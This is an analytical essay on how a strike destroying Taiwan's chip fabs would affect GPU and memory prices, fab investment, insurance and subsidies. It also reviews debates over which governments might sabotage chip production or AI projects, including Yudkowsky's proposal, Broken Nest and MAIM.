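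The drop would be smaller if AI companies took over wafers that had been going to phones. Designers would also have a reason to put more memory on each scarce processor. In late November 2026, according to EconoTimes, an H200 rented for $6.88 an hour and an H100, which differs mainly in having less memory, rented for $2.95. Contracts would slow the fall in prices too. Shilov puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, and any of these that obliged it to buy HBM would support memory makers' revenue for a while. SK Hynix also buys the bottom die of its newest HBM stacks from TSMC, so losing Taiwan's chip factories could reduce the supply of HBM as well as the demand for it.

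HBM makers could switch some of their production to the ordinary DRAM that phones and computers use. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that demand for AI was driving up the prices of DRAM and flash memory, and a strike would eventually reverse that rise. Phone and PC makers would also need less memory, because they would be short of processors. Memory prices might still jump in the first few days, as they did in 1993, if traders bought before working out which parts would be scarce. The memory shortage that SK Hynix expects to last until 2030 would probably end much sooner. Samsung would lose on memory but gain as one of the few foundries left with an advanced process.

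Equipment that is useful only alongside new GPUs, such as server racks and cooling systems, would become cheaper. Substitutes for new GPUs, including old data-centre chips and gaming cards, would become more expensive. Gaming card prices were already rising in November 2026, when Gigabyte and Asus raised their factory prices for models such as Nvidia's RTX 5080, according to DoNews.

### Rationing, export bans and seizure

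All these estimates assume that the highest bidder gets the chips. In a severe shortage, sellers and governments would probably allocate many of them in other ways, and advertised prices would then understate the shortage.

Nvidia already decides to some extent who can use its chips. In November 2026 it required partners that rent out GPUs overseas to reserve at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). After a strike on chip factories, Nvidia might keep its official prices fairly stable and sell the few chips it had to its best customers to avoid angering them. Other buyers would be unable to get chips at the official price and would have to turn to resellers.

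Export controls can push prices in opposite directions in different countries. In the same month that American buyers had a surplus, Downing reported that a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the Chinese black market, where prices were surging. EconoTimes expected the shortage there to delay new models from the Chinese developers Z.AI and Moonshot AI.

A ban on exporting new chips would have a limited effect in the first year, because few would be left to export. If the United States kept the entire surviving tenth of production, then with an elasticity of 1, rents after a year would be 2.2 times the no-strike level in America and 2.5 times elsewhere. Restrictions on remote access would separate the two markets much more, because most of the world's chips are in American data centres and foreign companies can rent them over the internet.

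Governments could also take some of the computing power. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of others. If governments reserved a fifth of all AI computing power after a strike, the supply left for everyone else would fall from 43% to 35% of the no-strike level. At an elasticity of 1, rents for those other customers would rise from 2.3 to 2.9 times the no-strike level. If a government then capped rents to protect universities and small companies, official rents might not rise, but customers would face long queues and AI companies would have to limit each user's usage.

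## Whether investors would build new factories

After a single strike, companies would very probably build new fabs, because the shortage would make them unusually profitable. If investors expected more strikes, they would want higher returns to make up for the risk, and private investment would become scarce if strikes seemed likely every few years. Governments might then pay for fabs themselves.

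In 2012, a reader of *Slowing Moore's Law* argued that sabotage would have a lasting effect only if it was frequent and damaging enough to lower the expected return on new fabs. The reader reasoned that money already spent on a fab is a sunk cost, so losing the fab might bankrupt its owner but wouldn't make a new one less profitable. A shortage would actually increase what the new fab could earn.

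### How much risk investors would accept

Suppose a fab costs I to build, earns C a year after running costs, and lasts ten years unless someone destroys it. If the chance of destruction is h each year and investors want a return of r, the fab's expected value is

V = Σ C × (1 − h)^t ÷ (1 + r)^t − I, summed from t = 1 to t = 10.

The term (1 − h)^t is the chance that the fab is still standing after t years, and dividing by (1 + r)^t discounts earnings that arrive later. A $25 billion fab that faces no threat breaks even at a 10% return if it earns about $4.1 billion a year.

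The table shows how that figure rises with the risk. It also converts earnings into wafer prices, using the accounts in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC's operations generated cash equal to about 62% of revenue that quarter, and the table assumes the same ratio for a new fab that breaks even with no threat.

| Yearly chance of destruction | Break-even earnings a year | Wafer price needed, compared with no threat | Break-even earnings if building takes three years |
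|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.1 billion | 1.0 times | $5.4 billion |
| 5% | $5.1 billion | 1.2 times | $8.0 billion |
| 10% | $6.4 billion | 1.4 times | $11.7 billion |
| 20% | $9.8 billion | 1.9 times | $25.4 billion |
| 50% | $30.0 billion | 4.9 times | $320 billion |

If a new factory had a 5% chance of being destroyed each year, investors would need wafer prices about 16% higher to justify building it, a small increase compared with the price rises a strike would cause. Even at a 20% yearly risk, wafer prices would need to be less than twice as high, while GPU rents would probably double or triple within a year if a tenth of production survived.

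The last column, which adds three years of construction, is much less encouraging. During those years the fab earns nothing, but someone could still destroy it. At a 20% yearly risk, only about half of new fabs would survive to open. These figures are somewhat too high, because companies pay for a fab in stages and would lose only what they had spent so far.

Investors would have very little evidence for estimating h. Laplace's rule of succession estimates yearly risk as the number of events plus one, divided by the number of years plus two. TSMC was founded in 1987, so one strike in about 40 years would suggest a yearly risk of 2 ÷ 42, or roughly 5%. But investors would pay more attention to whether the attacker still had the same motive and had threatened to strike again.

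### Whether buyers could pay

Another reader argued in 2012 that a fab costing several billion dollars was cheap, because people in rich countries could pay ten times as much for electronics if they had no alternative. Branwen disagreed, arguing that energy and other running costs already dominated the budgets of large data centres, so a tenfold rise in processor prices would be catastrophic for them. The most expensive Intel processor Branwen could find at one online shop cost $1,050, which suggested that even Intel could not charge its richest customers much more.

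The reader replied that if energy was such a large cost, higher processor prices would matter less. The arithmetic is correct. A tenfold rise in processor prices multiplies a data centre's total costs by 1.9 if processors make up a tenth of them, and by 5.5 if they make up half. The reader also compared chips to diamonds, suggesting that at ten times the price, people might buy a tenth as many and the industry would earn about as much as before. That implies a price elasticity of demand of about 1, which is probably close to the truth for AI computing power over a year or more.

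But an investor deciding whether to build a fab cares more about the price of wafers than the price of GPUs. Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up 13–14% of chip designers' spending on components. Logic dies therefore account for about 3.4% of a GPU's price. If wafers cost ten times as much and Nvidia passed on the extra cost, its GPUs would cost about 31% more. Renters accepted a larger increase in the spring of 2026, when H100 rents rose 40%.

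C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the July call that the company's customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price rise. He is probably right about makers of cheap phones, since he also said that more expensive components were already hurting price-sensitive markets. AI chip designers could survive such a rise much more easily.

TSMC has chosen to charge less than the shortage would allow. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and Wei joked that he was jealous of memory makers earning 86%. To reach 86% with the same costs, TSMC would have to raise its prices about 2.3 times. Wei said he wanted customers to succeed and to trust TSMC. As a result, much of the extra profit from the AI boom has gone to chip designers such as Nvidia, which do not build fabs. After a strike, more of that profit might go into new fabs if the surviving foundries charged more or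 if designers helped to pay for construction.

The calculation also suggests that a standing threat would have little effect on GPU prices if investors cared only about average returns. Raising wafer prices by 87% would compensate them for a 20% yearly risk but add only about 3% to the price of a GPU. If every component factory faced the same risk and raised its prices as much, GPUs would cost about 22% more. Real investors are more cautious than this. TSMC, for example, has been cautious in recent years despite being profitable.

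### Why TSMC has been slow to expand

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that TSMC has slowed the AI boom. Large technology companies began spending far more on data centres soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but TSMC's capital spending, mostly on factories and machines, fell in both 2023 and 2024. It then rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025. Thompson blames the earlier low spending for the later shortage of chips, because a new factory takes years to open.

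TSMC has since become more willing to invest. It originally planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, then raised the range to $60–64 billion in July. The midpoint of the new range is about 51% more than it spent in 2025, although Wei said that part of the latest increase came from higher machine prices. In October, the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the spending range unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

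Spending will probably rise again in 2027. TSMC has not given a figure, but Zhang reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. TSMC's board approved about $146.6 billion of investment in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). That money is for several years of construction and equipment, so it doesn't measure 2026 spending. The November approval was 2.7 times as large as the one a year earlier.

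TSMC has good reasons to be careful about building new fabs. Most of a foundry's costs come from building and equipping its fabs, so its costs barely fall if orders disappear. Thompson adds that too much capacity could weaken the company's pricing power for years. Wei said he was "very nervous" about AI demand and that careless investment would be a "big disaster" for TSMC.

Wei is also cautious about adding up what customers say they need. He said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth about how many chips it needed, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several AI companies may each plan to win the same business, so their combined orders can exceed what the market will support. TSMC has sent its own staff to check how quickly American data centres are being built and whether they have enough power.

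After a strike, investors would also have to guess how many rivals were building fabs. Suppose a $25 billion fab takes three years to build. It earns three times the basic break-even figure of $4.1 billion in each of its first two years, then half the break-even figure in each of the next eight because too many fabs have opened. At a 10% return, those earnings are worth $22.7 billion today, so the investor loses money even if nobody attacks the fab. If high prices lasted one more year, the earnings would be worth $28.4 billion and the investor would make a profit.

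Companies have made expensive mistakes of this kind. Atiq Raza, a former AMD executive quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, said that AMD never recovered from borrowing to build a fab in Dresden at least a year before it needed one. In January 2014, Intel stopped work on a new Arizona fab after spending about $1 billion on construction. But people have often underestimated how much investors will pay. One analyst predicted that from 2014 manufacturers would be unable to recover the cost of the most advanced equipment, yet three companies now make 2nm chips.

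TSMC's caution is evidence that high demand alone does not produce fast investment, but a strike would remove some of the reasons for that caution. The shortage of capacity would be obvious, and chip designers could protect builders against a later fall in prices by paying in advance or promising to buy a fixed amount for several years. Dow wanted a five-year promise of this kind in 1993 before it would spend a few million dollars restarting its resin plant, so the builder of a $25 billion fab would certainly ask for one.

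A strike that destroyed TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would also help its competitors, Samsung and Intel, by giving them more orders than they could fill. Stratechery argues that TSMC would invest faster if it feared losing business to them, but both have struggled to attract large customers. Moving to a new foundry is risky and takes years, and customers have had little reason to do it while TSMC offers better technology and service.

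### Whether the companies would survive

*Slowing Moore's Law* doubted that a foundry could survive losing one or two fabs. When Branwen wrote it, TSMC was building a fab for about $9.3 billion, or eight months of its 2010 revenue. TSMC's revenue has since grown much faster than the cost of a fab. A $25 billion fab now costs about seven weeks of revenue, so TSMC could easily survive the loss of one.

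Losing every fab in Taiwan would be far more serious. TSMC had $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, according to Zhang, enough in principle to build five fabs at $25 billion each. But it would also have to pay debts and wages after losing most of its income, and lenders might hesitate to support it. If TSMC went bankrupt, another company could preserve its knowledge by buying its overseas fabs and hiring its engineers. The main danger is that experienced teams would break up while courts and creditors argued over who owned its assets.

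Equipment makers would lose their largest customer when their machines were most needed. If replacement orders came quickly, ASML would have more than it could fill, but if buyers hesitated for a year or two, ASML and its suppliers might cut staff and cancel expansion plans. A long pause looks unlikely while chipmakers elsewhere are short of machines. An analyst on TSMC's July call noted that ASML had just announced plans to expand its output of EUV machines for 2028.

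### Insurance and public money

Ordinary property insurance excludes war damage, and private insurers would have trouble offering separate war cover for fabs. They normally spread their risk over many properties that rarely suffer losses at the same time, but a single strike could destroy many fabs. For a $25 billion fab with a 5% yearly risk of destruction, the premium would have to be at least $1.25 billion a year. At a 20% risk it would be at least $5 billion, which is more than a fab that faced no threat would need to earn in a year to break even.

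Stratechery notes that it is hard to get companies to pay for protection against geopolitical risks that may never materialise. They would be more willing after a strike, but governments would probably have to provide the insurance. The United States did this in the Second World War, when its War Damage Corporation insured private property against enemy attack. Government insurance would let a company build a fab without risking its own survival, though it would not make an attack less likely.

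Governments could also pay part of the construction cost. In the basic calculation, a subsidy would have to cover 21% of the cost to offset a 5% yearly risk, 37% for a 10% risk, 58% for a 20% risk and 86% for a 50% risk.

The United States already subsidises fabs on a large scale. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. Investors already use this credit to cover the higher cost of building in America. Without that extra cost, a 35% credit would almost offset a 10% yearly risk of destruction. The $39 billion would pay the 58% subsidy for fewer than three $25 billion fabs, so rebuilding under a serious threat would need a much larger programme.

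New factories would need a company that knew how to run them, as well as money. Wei said in July that government money was "nice to have", and that TSMC received some too, but that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust mattered most. He has an interest in saying this, because TSMC has the most to lose from subsidised competitors. Still, a government could pay for a building much more quickly than it could assemble a team able to achieve good yields.

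### Dispersed and hardened factories

Companies could also reduce the damage from another strike by spreading fabs across several countries. TSMC is already doing this for commercial and political reasons. It plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and in October 2026 Wei said it was also looking at sites in Texas. But Taiwan's government had approved only $44 billion of TSMC's American investment since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). Wei gave no firm schedule for the rest and said it would depend on the market.

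Making chips outside Taiwan is more expensive. In July, TSMC expected new overseas fabs to reduce its overall gross margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and by 3–4 points later. If those fabs made a fifth of its output, a 3–4 point reduction would mean that their margins were 15–20 points below those in Taiwan. A dollar's worth of chips would then cost about 47–52 cents to make abroad, compared with roughly 32 cents in Taiwan. AI companies could afford the added cost because wafers account for little of a GPU's price, but it would matter more to phone makers.

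Spreading factories across several sites protects a company from ruin more than it improves its average return. Suppose a company has five equal sites, each with an independent 20% chance of destruction every year. It would still lose an average of 20% of its capacity a year, the same as if everything stood in one place. But its chance of losing everything in the same year would fall from 20% to 0.03%. The benefit would be smaller if one attacker could strike several sites at once, or larger if fear of fighting several countries kept it from attacking. Governments dispersed factories during the Second World War for similar reasons.

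Companies could instead reinforce their fabs or build them underground. *Slowing Moore's Law* estimated in 2012 that this would add about 25% to the cost at best and more than 500% at worst. The lower estimate came from underground power stations and waste-treatment plants in Norway, which did not have to withstand the heaviest military weapons. The higher one came from the cost of Cheyenne Mountain, an American military command centre. Both estimates are rough because neither was based on a chip factory.

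At the lower price, hardening could be worthwhile. If it cut the yearly risk from 20% to 5%, the fab would need to earn $6.4 billion a year to break even instead of $9.8 billion, including the extra construction cost. At the higher price, a $25 billion fab would cost $150 billion and would need to earn $24.4 billion a year to break even, even if hardening made it completely safe. Hardening would then make sense only if an ordinary fab faced a yearly risk above about 44%. A government might still pay for one such plant to guarantee a small supply of military chips, but probably nobody would rebuild the whole industry this way.

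### After a single strike

If investors believed that no second strike was coming, money for rebuilding would probably be available before long, because the surviving foundries would have desperate customers and several governments would have strong reasons to offer subsidies. A longer delay would come from the three to five years it takes to build a fab and reach high volume.

Companies would start with fabs already under construction, because the money already spent doesn't affect whether finishing them is worthwhile. A company that had spent $10 billion on a $25 billion fab would need to recover only the remaining $15 billion to justify finishing it. If we ignore the remaining construction time, expected earnings of $2.4 billion a year would be enough, instead of $4.1 billion.

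TSMC did not increase its annual spending until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Chipmakers would probably hesitate for less time after a strike because the shortage would be obvious, but they might still spend months negotiating advance payments and government guarantees. A single strike would therefore delay the growth of chip production for years without permanently making fabs a bad investment.

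### Under a standing threat

A credible threat to destroy every replacement would discourage private investors much more. If wafer prices stayed at twice their normal level, a fab that took three years to build would break even at a yearly risk of destruction of about 12.5%, or one successful strike every eight years on average. If prices stayed at ten times normal, the break-even risk would be about 35%, but only 27% of new fabs would then survive to open. Few company boards would accept those odds, even if the surviving fabs earned enough to pay for the rest.

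These limits apply to investors who need a profit. A government that considered AI chips essential to its security could keep building at a loss, just as governments pay for weapons. Governments and private companies would also have an incentive to build where an attack seemed least likely. If the attacker spared fabs on its own territory or in allied countries, investors would move there, and the threat would change where the world makes its chips more than how many it eventually makes. To keep worldwide production low for decades, the attacker would have to threaten new fabs almost everywhere and convince investors and governments that it would carry out the threat each time.

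## Which governments would have a reason to strike

Only a government with a strong and lasting motive would keep chip production low for decades. Public debate tends to mix several possible motives together. A government might fear AI itself, or fear only that a rival will get the most powerful AI first. It might want to keep an invader from capturing Taiwan's fabs, or hope that a threat of sabotage will make every country more cautious. Different motives would lead different governments to strike at different times.

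### Fear of AI itself

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen predicts "with ~100% confidence" that no country will ever make a conventional military attack on chip fabs to delay AI. The argument is based on nuclear history. For a few years after 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it expected the Soviet Union to need another five to ten years to build its own. Some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union before then, while others wanted to send it an ultimatum or give a world government sole control of the bomb. Almost everyone agreed that the weapons worked, that Stalin wanted them and that a standoff between nuclear powers would be dangerous, yet the United States chose an arms race over any of these measures. Branwen thinks the case for attacking fabs is weaker in every way.

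American leaders in 1946 had seen what a nuclear bomb did to Hiroshima, while experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be. A government that attacked chip factories out of fear of AI would be starting a war to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Fear of retaliation may explain American restraint better than doubt about the danger does, because the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe and would have fought back. Governments have been more willing to bomb the nuclear programmes of weaker countries, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States did in Iran in 2025. This explanation also suggests that fabs are unlikely targets, because attacking those in Taiwan would risk a war with the United States, and attacking those in China would risk a war with China.

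The two dangers also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States could still deter an attack with its own. A government convinced that advanced AI would escape human control could not protect itself this way, because building its own system would add to the danger. Its leaders would therefore have a stronger reason to act than President Truman had.

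Even so, Branwen's prediction is probably right, because a government that feared AI would have easier ways to slow it. Nearly all leading-edge fabs are in the United States or in places friendly to it, and they rely on American and allied machines. The US government could restrict the chips or the machines by law, and would gain nothing by bombing its own suppliers. A country that attacked alone would also suffer the losses of the war, while every other country shared the benefit of slower AI.

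Branwen uses the same history to argue that controls can work without war. In the 1940s people expected nuclear weapons to spread from country to country. Sixty-seven years after Hiroshima, Branwen counted only eight nuclear powers, and several countries had given up their weapons or their programmes. The newcomers' bombs were also crude compared with American and Russian designs. Branwen concludes that governments can restrict the most advanced technology more easily than older and simpler versions, which would make an agreement on leading-edge chips more feasible.

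Such an agreement would need China, but Branwen gives several reasons to doubt that China would join. The Chinese government depends on economic growth for its authority. It tends to see international agreements as tools of a system biased against it, and it feels entitled to develop as Western countries did. The big chip companies would also lobby against any limits. Branwen wrote this in 2012 and expected some of these attitudes to soften by 2040. If China refused and kept making chips, destroying the fabs elsewhere would increase its share of the world's computing power, which a Western government worried about AI would be unlikely to want.

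Nearly 100% confidence is still too high for a forecast based mainly on one country's decisions in the 1940s. "Very unlikely" would be fairer. The forecast also covers only attacks meant to delay AI, so a strike with another purpose would not refute it.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

The best-known call to use force against AI concerned data centres, not fabs. It came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME magazine, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down all large GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement started building a cluster,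 the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not meant that anyone should use nuclear weapons first.

He did not mention chip factories. He wanted governments to track every GPU sold, which assumes that factories keep making them. Data centres also suit his purpose better, because they hold the chips that a developer is about to use. A country could avoid an attack on its data centres by obeying the ban, whereas an attack on a fab would affect thousands of customers, most of whom would have broken no rule.

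On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that no treaty allows its members to use force against a country that never signed it, unless that country attacks first. Yudkowsky's defenders had cited Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, but the reader replied that this attack was unlawful. The United Nations Security Council could authorise force against a country outside the treaty, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, so this option would be unavailable in the cases that matter most.

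Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* put the risk at about 1% and said most people would call the proposal deranged at that level but would support it at 50%. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is already 80 million.

The case for a strike depends heavily on how likely a government thinks extinction is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that delaying AI would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that the attack had a 10% chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people. The attack would kill an average of 10 million people. It would save an average of 8 million if the original risk was 1%, and 400 million if it was 50%. Few leaders are confident enough that the risk is anywhere near 50% to start a war. They would also have to believe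 that a delay of a year or two would make AI safer, which depends on what researchers did with the time.

### Fear that a rival will win

A government that wants powerful AI might still want to stop a rival from getting it first. China is the country most often discussed. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that American export controls have weakened one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone. China used to need TSMC's chips, and a war would probably destroy the factories that made them. The United States began restricting Chinese technology companies in 2018 and barred Huawei from TSMC in 2020. Chinese developers have since learned to manage with chips from SMIC, while American AI companies have come to depend on Taiwan almost completely.

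Thompson also thinks that AI could lead China to act sooner. China's military position around Taiwan improves every year, so its leaders have had good reason to wait. But if the United States seemed close to building AI that could decide a war, waiting would become riskier than acting. In January 2026, he wrote in Stratechery that China's best strategy would then be "taking TSMC off of the board".

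Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, add that China's opportunity may be shrinking. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it does, cutting off Taiwan would slow American AI much less, so a Chinese government that wanted to slow it this way would have to act before then. Several political dates also fall before 2030. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

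They avoid presenting AI as the main cause of a possible war. They think politics will matter most to Beijing, which has strong reasons to wait. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about whether its military is ready. Chinese leaders may also think that Americans exaggerate how close human-level AI is. Chinese companies appear to be putting more effort into practical uses such as robotics, and China has other ways to pressure the United States, such as limiting exports of rare earth metals.

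China wanted Taiwan long before the island had any fabs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. This is a good argument against the claim that chips would cause an invasion. It is a weaker argument against Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who argue only that AI could give China one more reason to invade and a reason to do it earlier. Even if China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years, a new development could still affect when it decides to invade.

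Whether China would gain from the loss of Taiwan's fabs depends on what its leaders want. In the table, the world's present stock is 100, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. Huawei's output at today's rate adds at most 5 a year, and all of it is assumed to stay in China.

| Situation after three years | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike, and both stocks grow at today's rate | 1,152 | 160 | 7.2 times |
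| Only Huawei still makes AI chips, at today's rate | 72 | 25 | 2.9 times |
| Only Huawei makes AI chips, and its output doubles every year | 72 | 45 | 1.6 times |
| Huawei continues at today's rate, and other fabs supply America with 5 a year | 87 | 25 | 3.5 times |

If a strike stopped all production except Huawei's, the American lead would shrink by more than half in three years, even if Huawei made no more chips than it does now. But China would have 84% less computing power than if it had not struck. A strike would therefore appeal to leaders who cared mainly about catching up with the United States, but it would badly set back any plan to use AI throughout the Chinese economy.

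The table probably overstates China's position. Thompson notes that SMIC's most advanced process depends almost entirely on Western equipment, and the United States and its allies would surely stop supplying parts for it after an attack on Taiwan. If Huawei's output then collapsed too, the United States would keep its sevenfold lead. The United States would still have the larger stock in every row, as *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* tentatively predicts. The American government could also respond by pooling its companies' chips in a single project.

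China would also have a problem with timing. A strike on fabs would not affect chips already in American data centres, so China would have to act a few years before the United States built a decisive AI system. At that point Chinese leaders would be less sure that the system was coming, and they would be accepting the near-certain harms of a war to prevent something that might never happen.

Leaders' beliefs are central to research on preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that make such a war more or less likely and applies them to a race for human-level AI. The newsletter Import AI summarized the paper as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter concluded that advisers who tell leaders how much AI could change the world might help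 them prepare, but might also persuade some of them that they must not let a rival develop powerful AI first.

Russia has less to lose from a chip shortage than China or the United States because its AI industry is weak and, as *Slowing Moore's Law* notes, it has no part in advanced chipmaking. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. But Russia would have a strong reason not to attack Taiwan's fabs, because doing so would also hurt China, which Russia relies on heavily for trade.

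The United States has little reason to attack Chinese fabs to protect its lead. Huawei's share of the world's AI chips is small, and export controls already limit its growth at far less risk.

Thompson proposes making China depend on Taiwan again by letting Huawei order chips from TSMC and letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best products, while tightening the ban on selling them chipmaking machines. He admits that this would let China develop AI much faster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to selling China advanced chips, which he compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict. The more China depends on Taiwan's fabs, the less it gains by destroying them, but the more computing power it has for its own AI. American policy has been inconsistent. Early in 2026 the government was moving to allow sales of Nvidia's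 H200 to China, but by November a new export-control order had left chips unsold in the United States.

### Keeping the fabs from an invader

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), the US Army War College paper on threatening TSMC, distinguishes two ways to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Deterrence by denial means convincing China that an invasion would fail. Deterrence by punishment means convincing it that even a successful invasion would do China more harm than good. McKinney and Harris thought denial was becoming less believable as China's military grew stronger. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond.

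McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to deter China by threatening punishment, mainly the loss of TSMC's fabs. Their paper's title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. In 2020 China made only 6% of the chips it used, and McKinney and Harris expected that losing TSMC would bring its high-tech industries to a halt in the middle of a war. The economic damage would last for years and threaten a Communist Party that has promised its people growth and stability. The plan also included economic sanctions and helping TSMC's engineers leave the island. To make peace more attractive, the United States would promise not to support Taiwan's independence.

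It would be hard to make China believe the threat, because Chinese leaders would know that Taiwan had nothing to gain from ruining its own economy once an invasion had succeeded. McKinney and Harris acknowledge this and suggest that Taiwan make the destruction automatic. They also cite Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines during the Second World War to discourage a German invasion. They concede that none of their proposed punishments would be enough on its own.

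Export controls have weakened the threat since 2021. China still uses many chips made in Taiwan, but the United States has already cut China off from most of the best ones for AI. Thompson's argument therefore counts against the plan, because a country has less to fear from losing chips it already can't buy.

Robert O'Brien, the former US national security adviser, was more concerned with what China would gain. In November 2022 he compared control of Taiwan's factories to OPEC's power over oil, according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. In March 2023 he said that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands, Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) reported. Asked whether the plants would really be gone, he said, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." He had left office two years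 earlier, and he did not say that the government had a plan to destroy the plants.

Critics reply that nobody needs to destroy the fabs to keep China from using them. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that the fabs need a constant supply of American and allied equipment and services, which Washington could cut off. China could then not maintain the machines, let alone develop better ones. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, said similarly in 2022 that even if China captured the golden hen, the hen would not be able to lay golden eggs.

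This argument is convincing for long-term production but less so for the first few months. The unfinished chips in Taiwan's factories could eventually add nearly a third to the world's AI computing power. That addition would be about three times China's current total. China would need high-bandwidth memory to finish the chips, and most of it comes from South Korea and the United States, which would presumably stop supplying it. Still, an American president might not want to rely on sanctions alone if China could gain that much computing power.

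Talking about such plans also has drawbacks. After reports of an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" spread in Chinese state media in early 2023, China's foreign minister used the phrase to question American motives. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that such talk could make Taiwanese people less willing to resist an invasion. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects to the plans themselves because Taiwan's military would need advanced chips for its own missiles during the war. It favors threatening China with a chip embargo instead.

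O'Brien's remarks are therefore poor evidence that the United States would attack fabs to slow AI, because he wanted the fabs to keep supplying America for as long as possible. But if a war over Taiwan broke out, either side might well destroy the fabs, which would slow AI whether or not anyone intended it.

### MAIM and the threat of sabotage

McKinney and Harris wanted a threat that nobody would have to carry out. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied a similar idea to AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, because the winner might dominate everyone else. Each power would threaten to sabotage such a project, and each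 would hold back from its own because it expected the others to sabotage it.

The threat is aimed at AI projects and the data centres that run them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss fabs mainly as something the United States should build at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan can't cut off its chip supply. In their later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip supply chains as one reason AI projects are open to disruption, and say that powerful states could block them for months or years. They do not propose destroying fabs.

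Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear weapons is flawed. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A country might also hide its most advanced work, or do it in data centres that look like any others. Sabotage might fail, since a developer could move its training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may also not be believable. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

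Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate the others. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind, and it could probably have stolen the best American models if it had tried. Submarines and other nuclear forces might survive even against an enemy with much better AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that there is a clear line, which is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They expect superintelligence to take months or years to follow, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that a threat can work without an exact limit. For example, the United States has never said how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this.

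Hendrycks and Khoja's other main answer is that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A country only has to disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction requires a country to survive an attack, identify the attacker and strike back. They call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most such action would be preventive rather than preemptive, since the feared harm could still be years away.

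Researchers disagree about whether the threat would stop anyone. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, objected that a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Their reply is plausible, but it implies that MAIM might only slow a race and make it more expensive.

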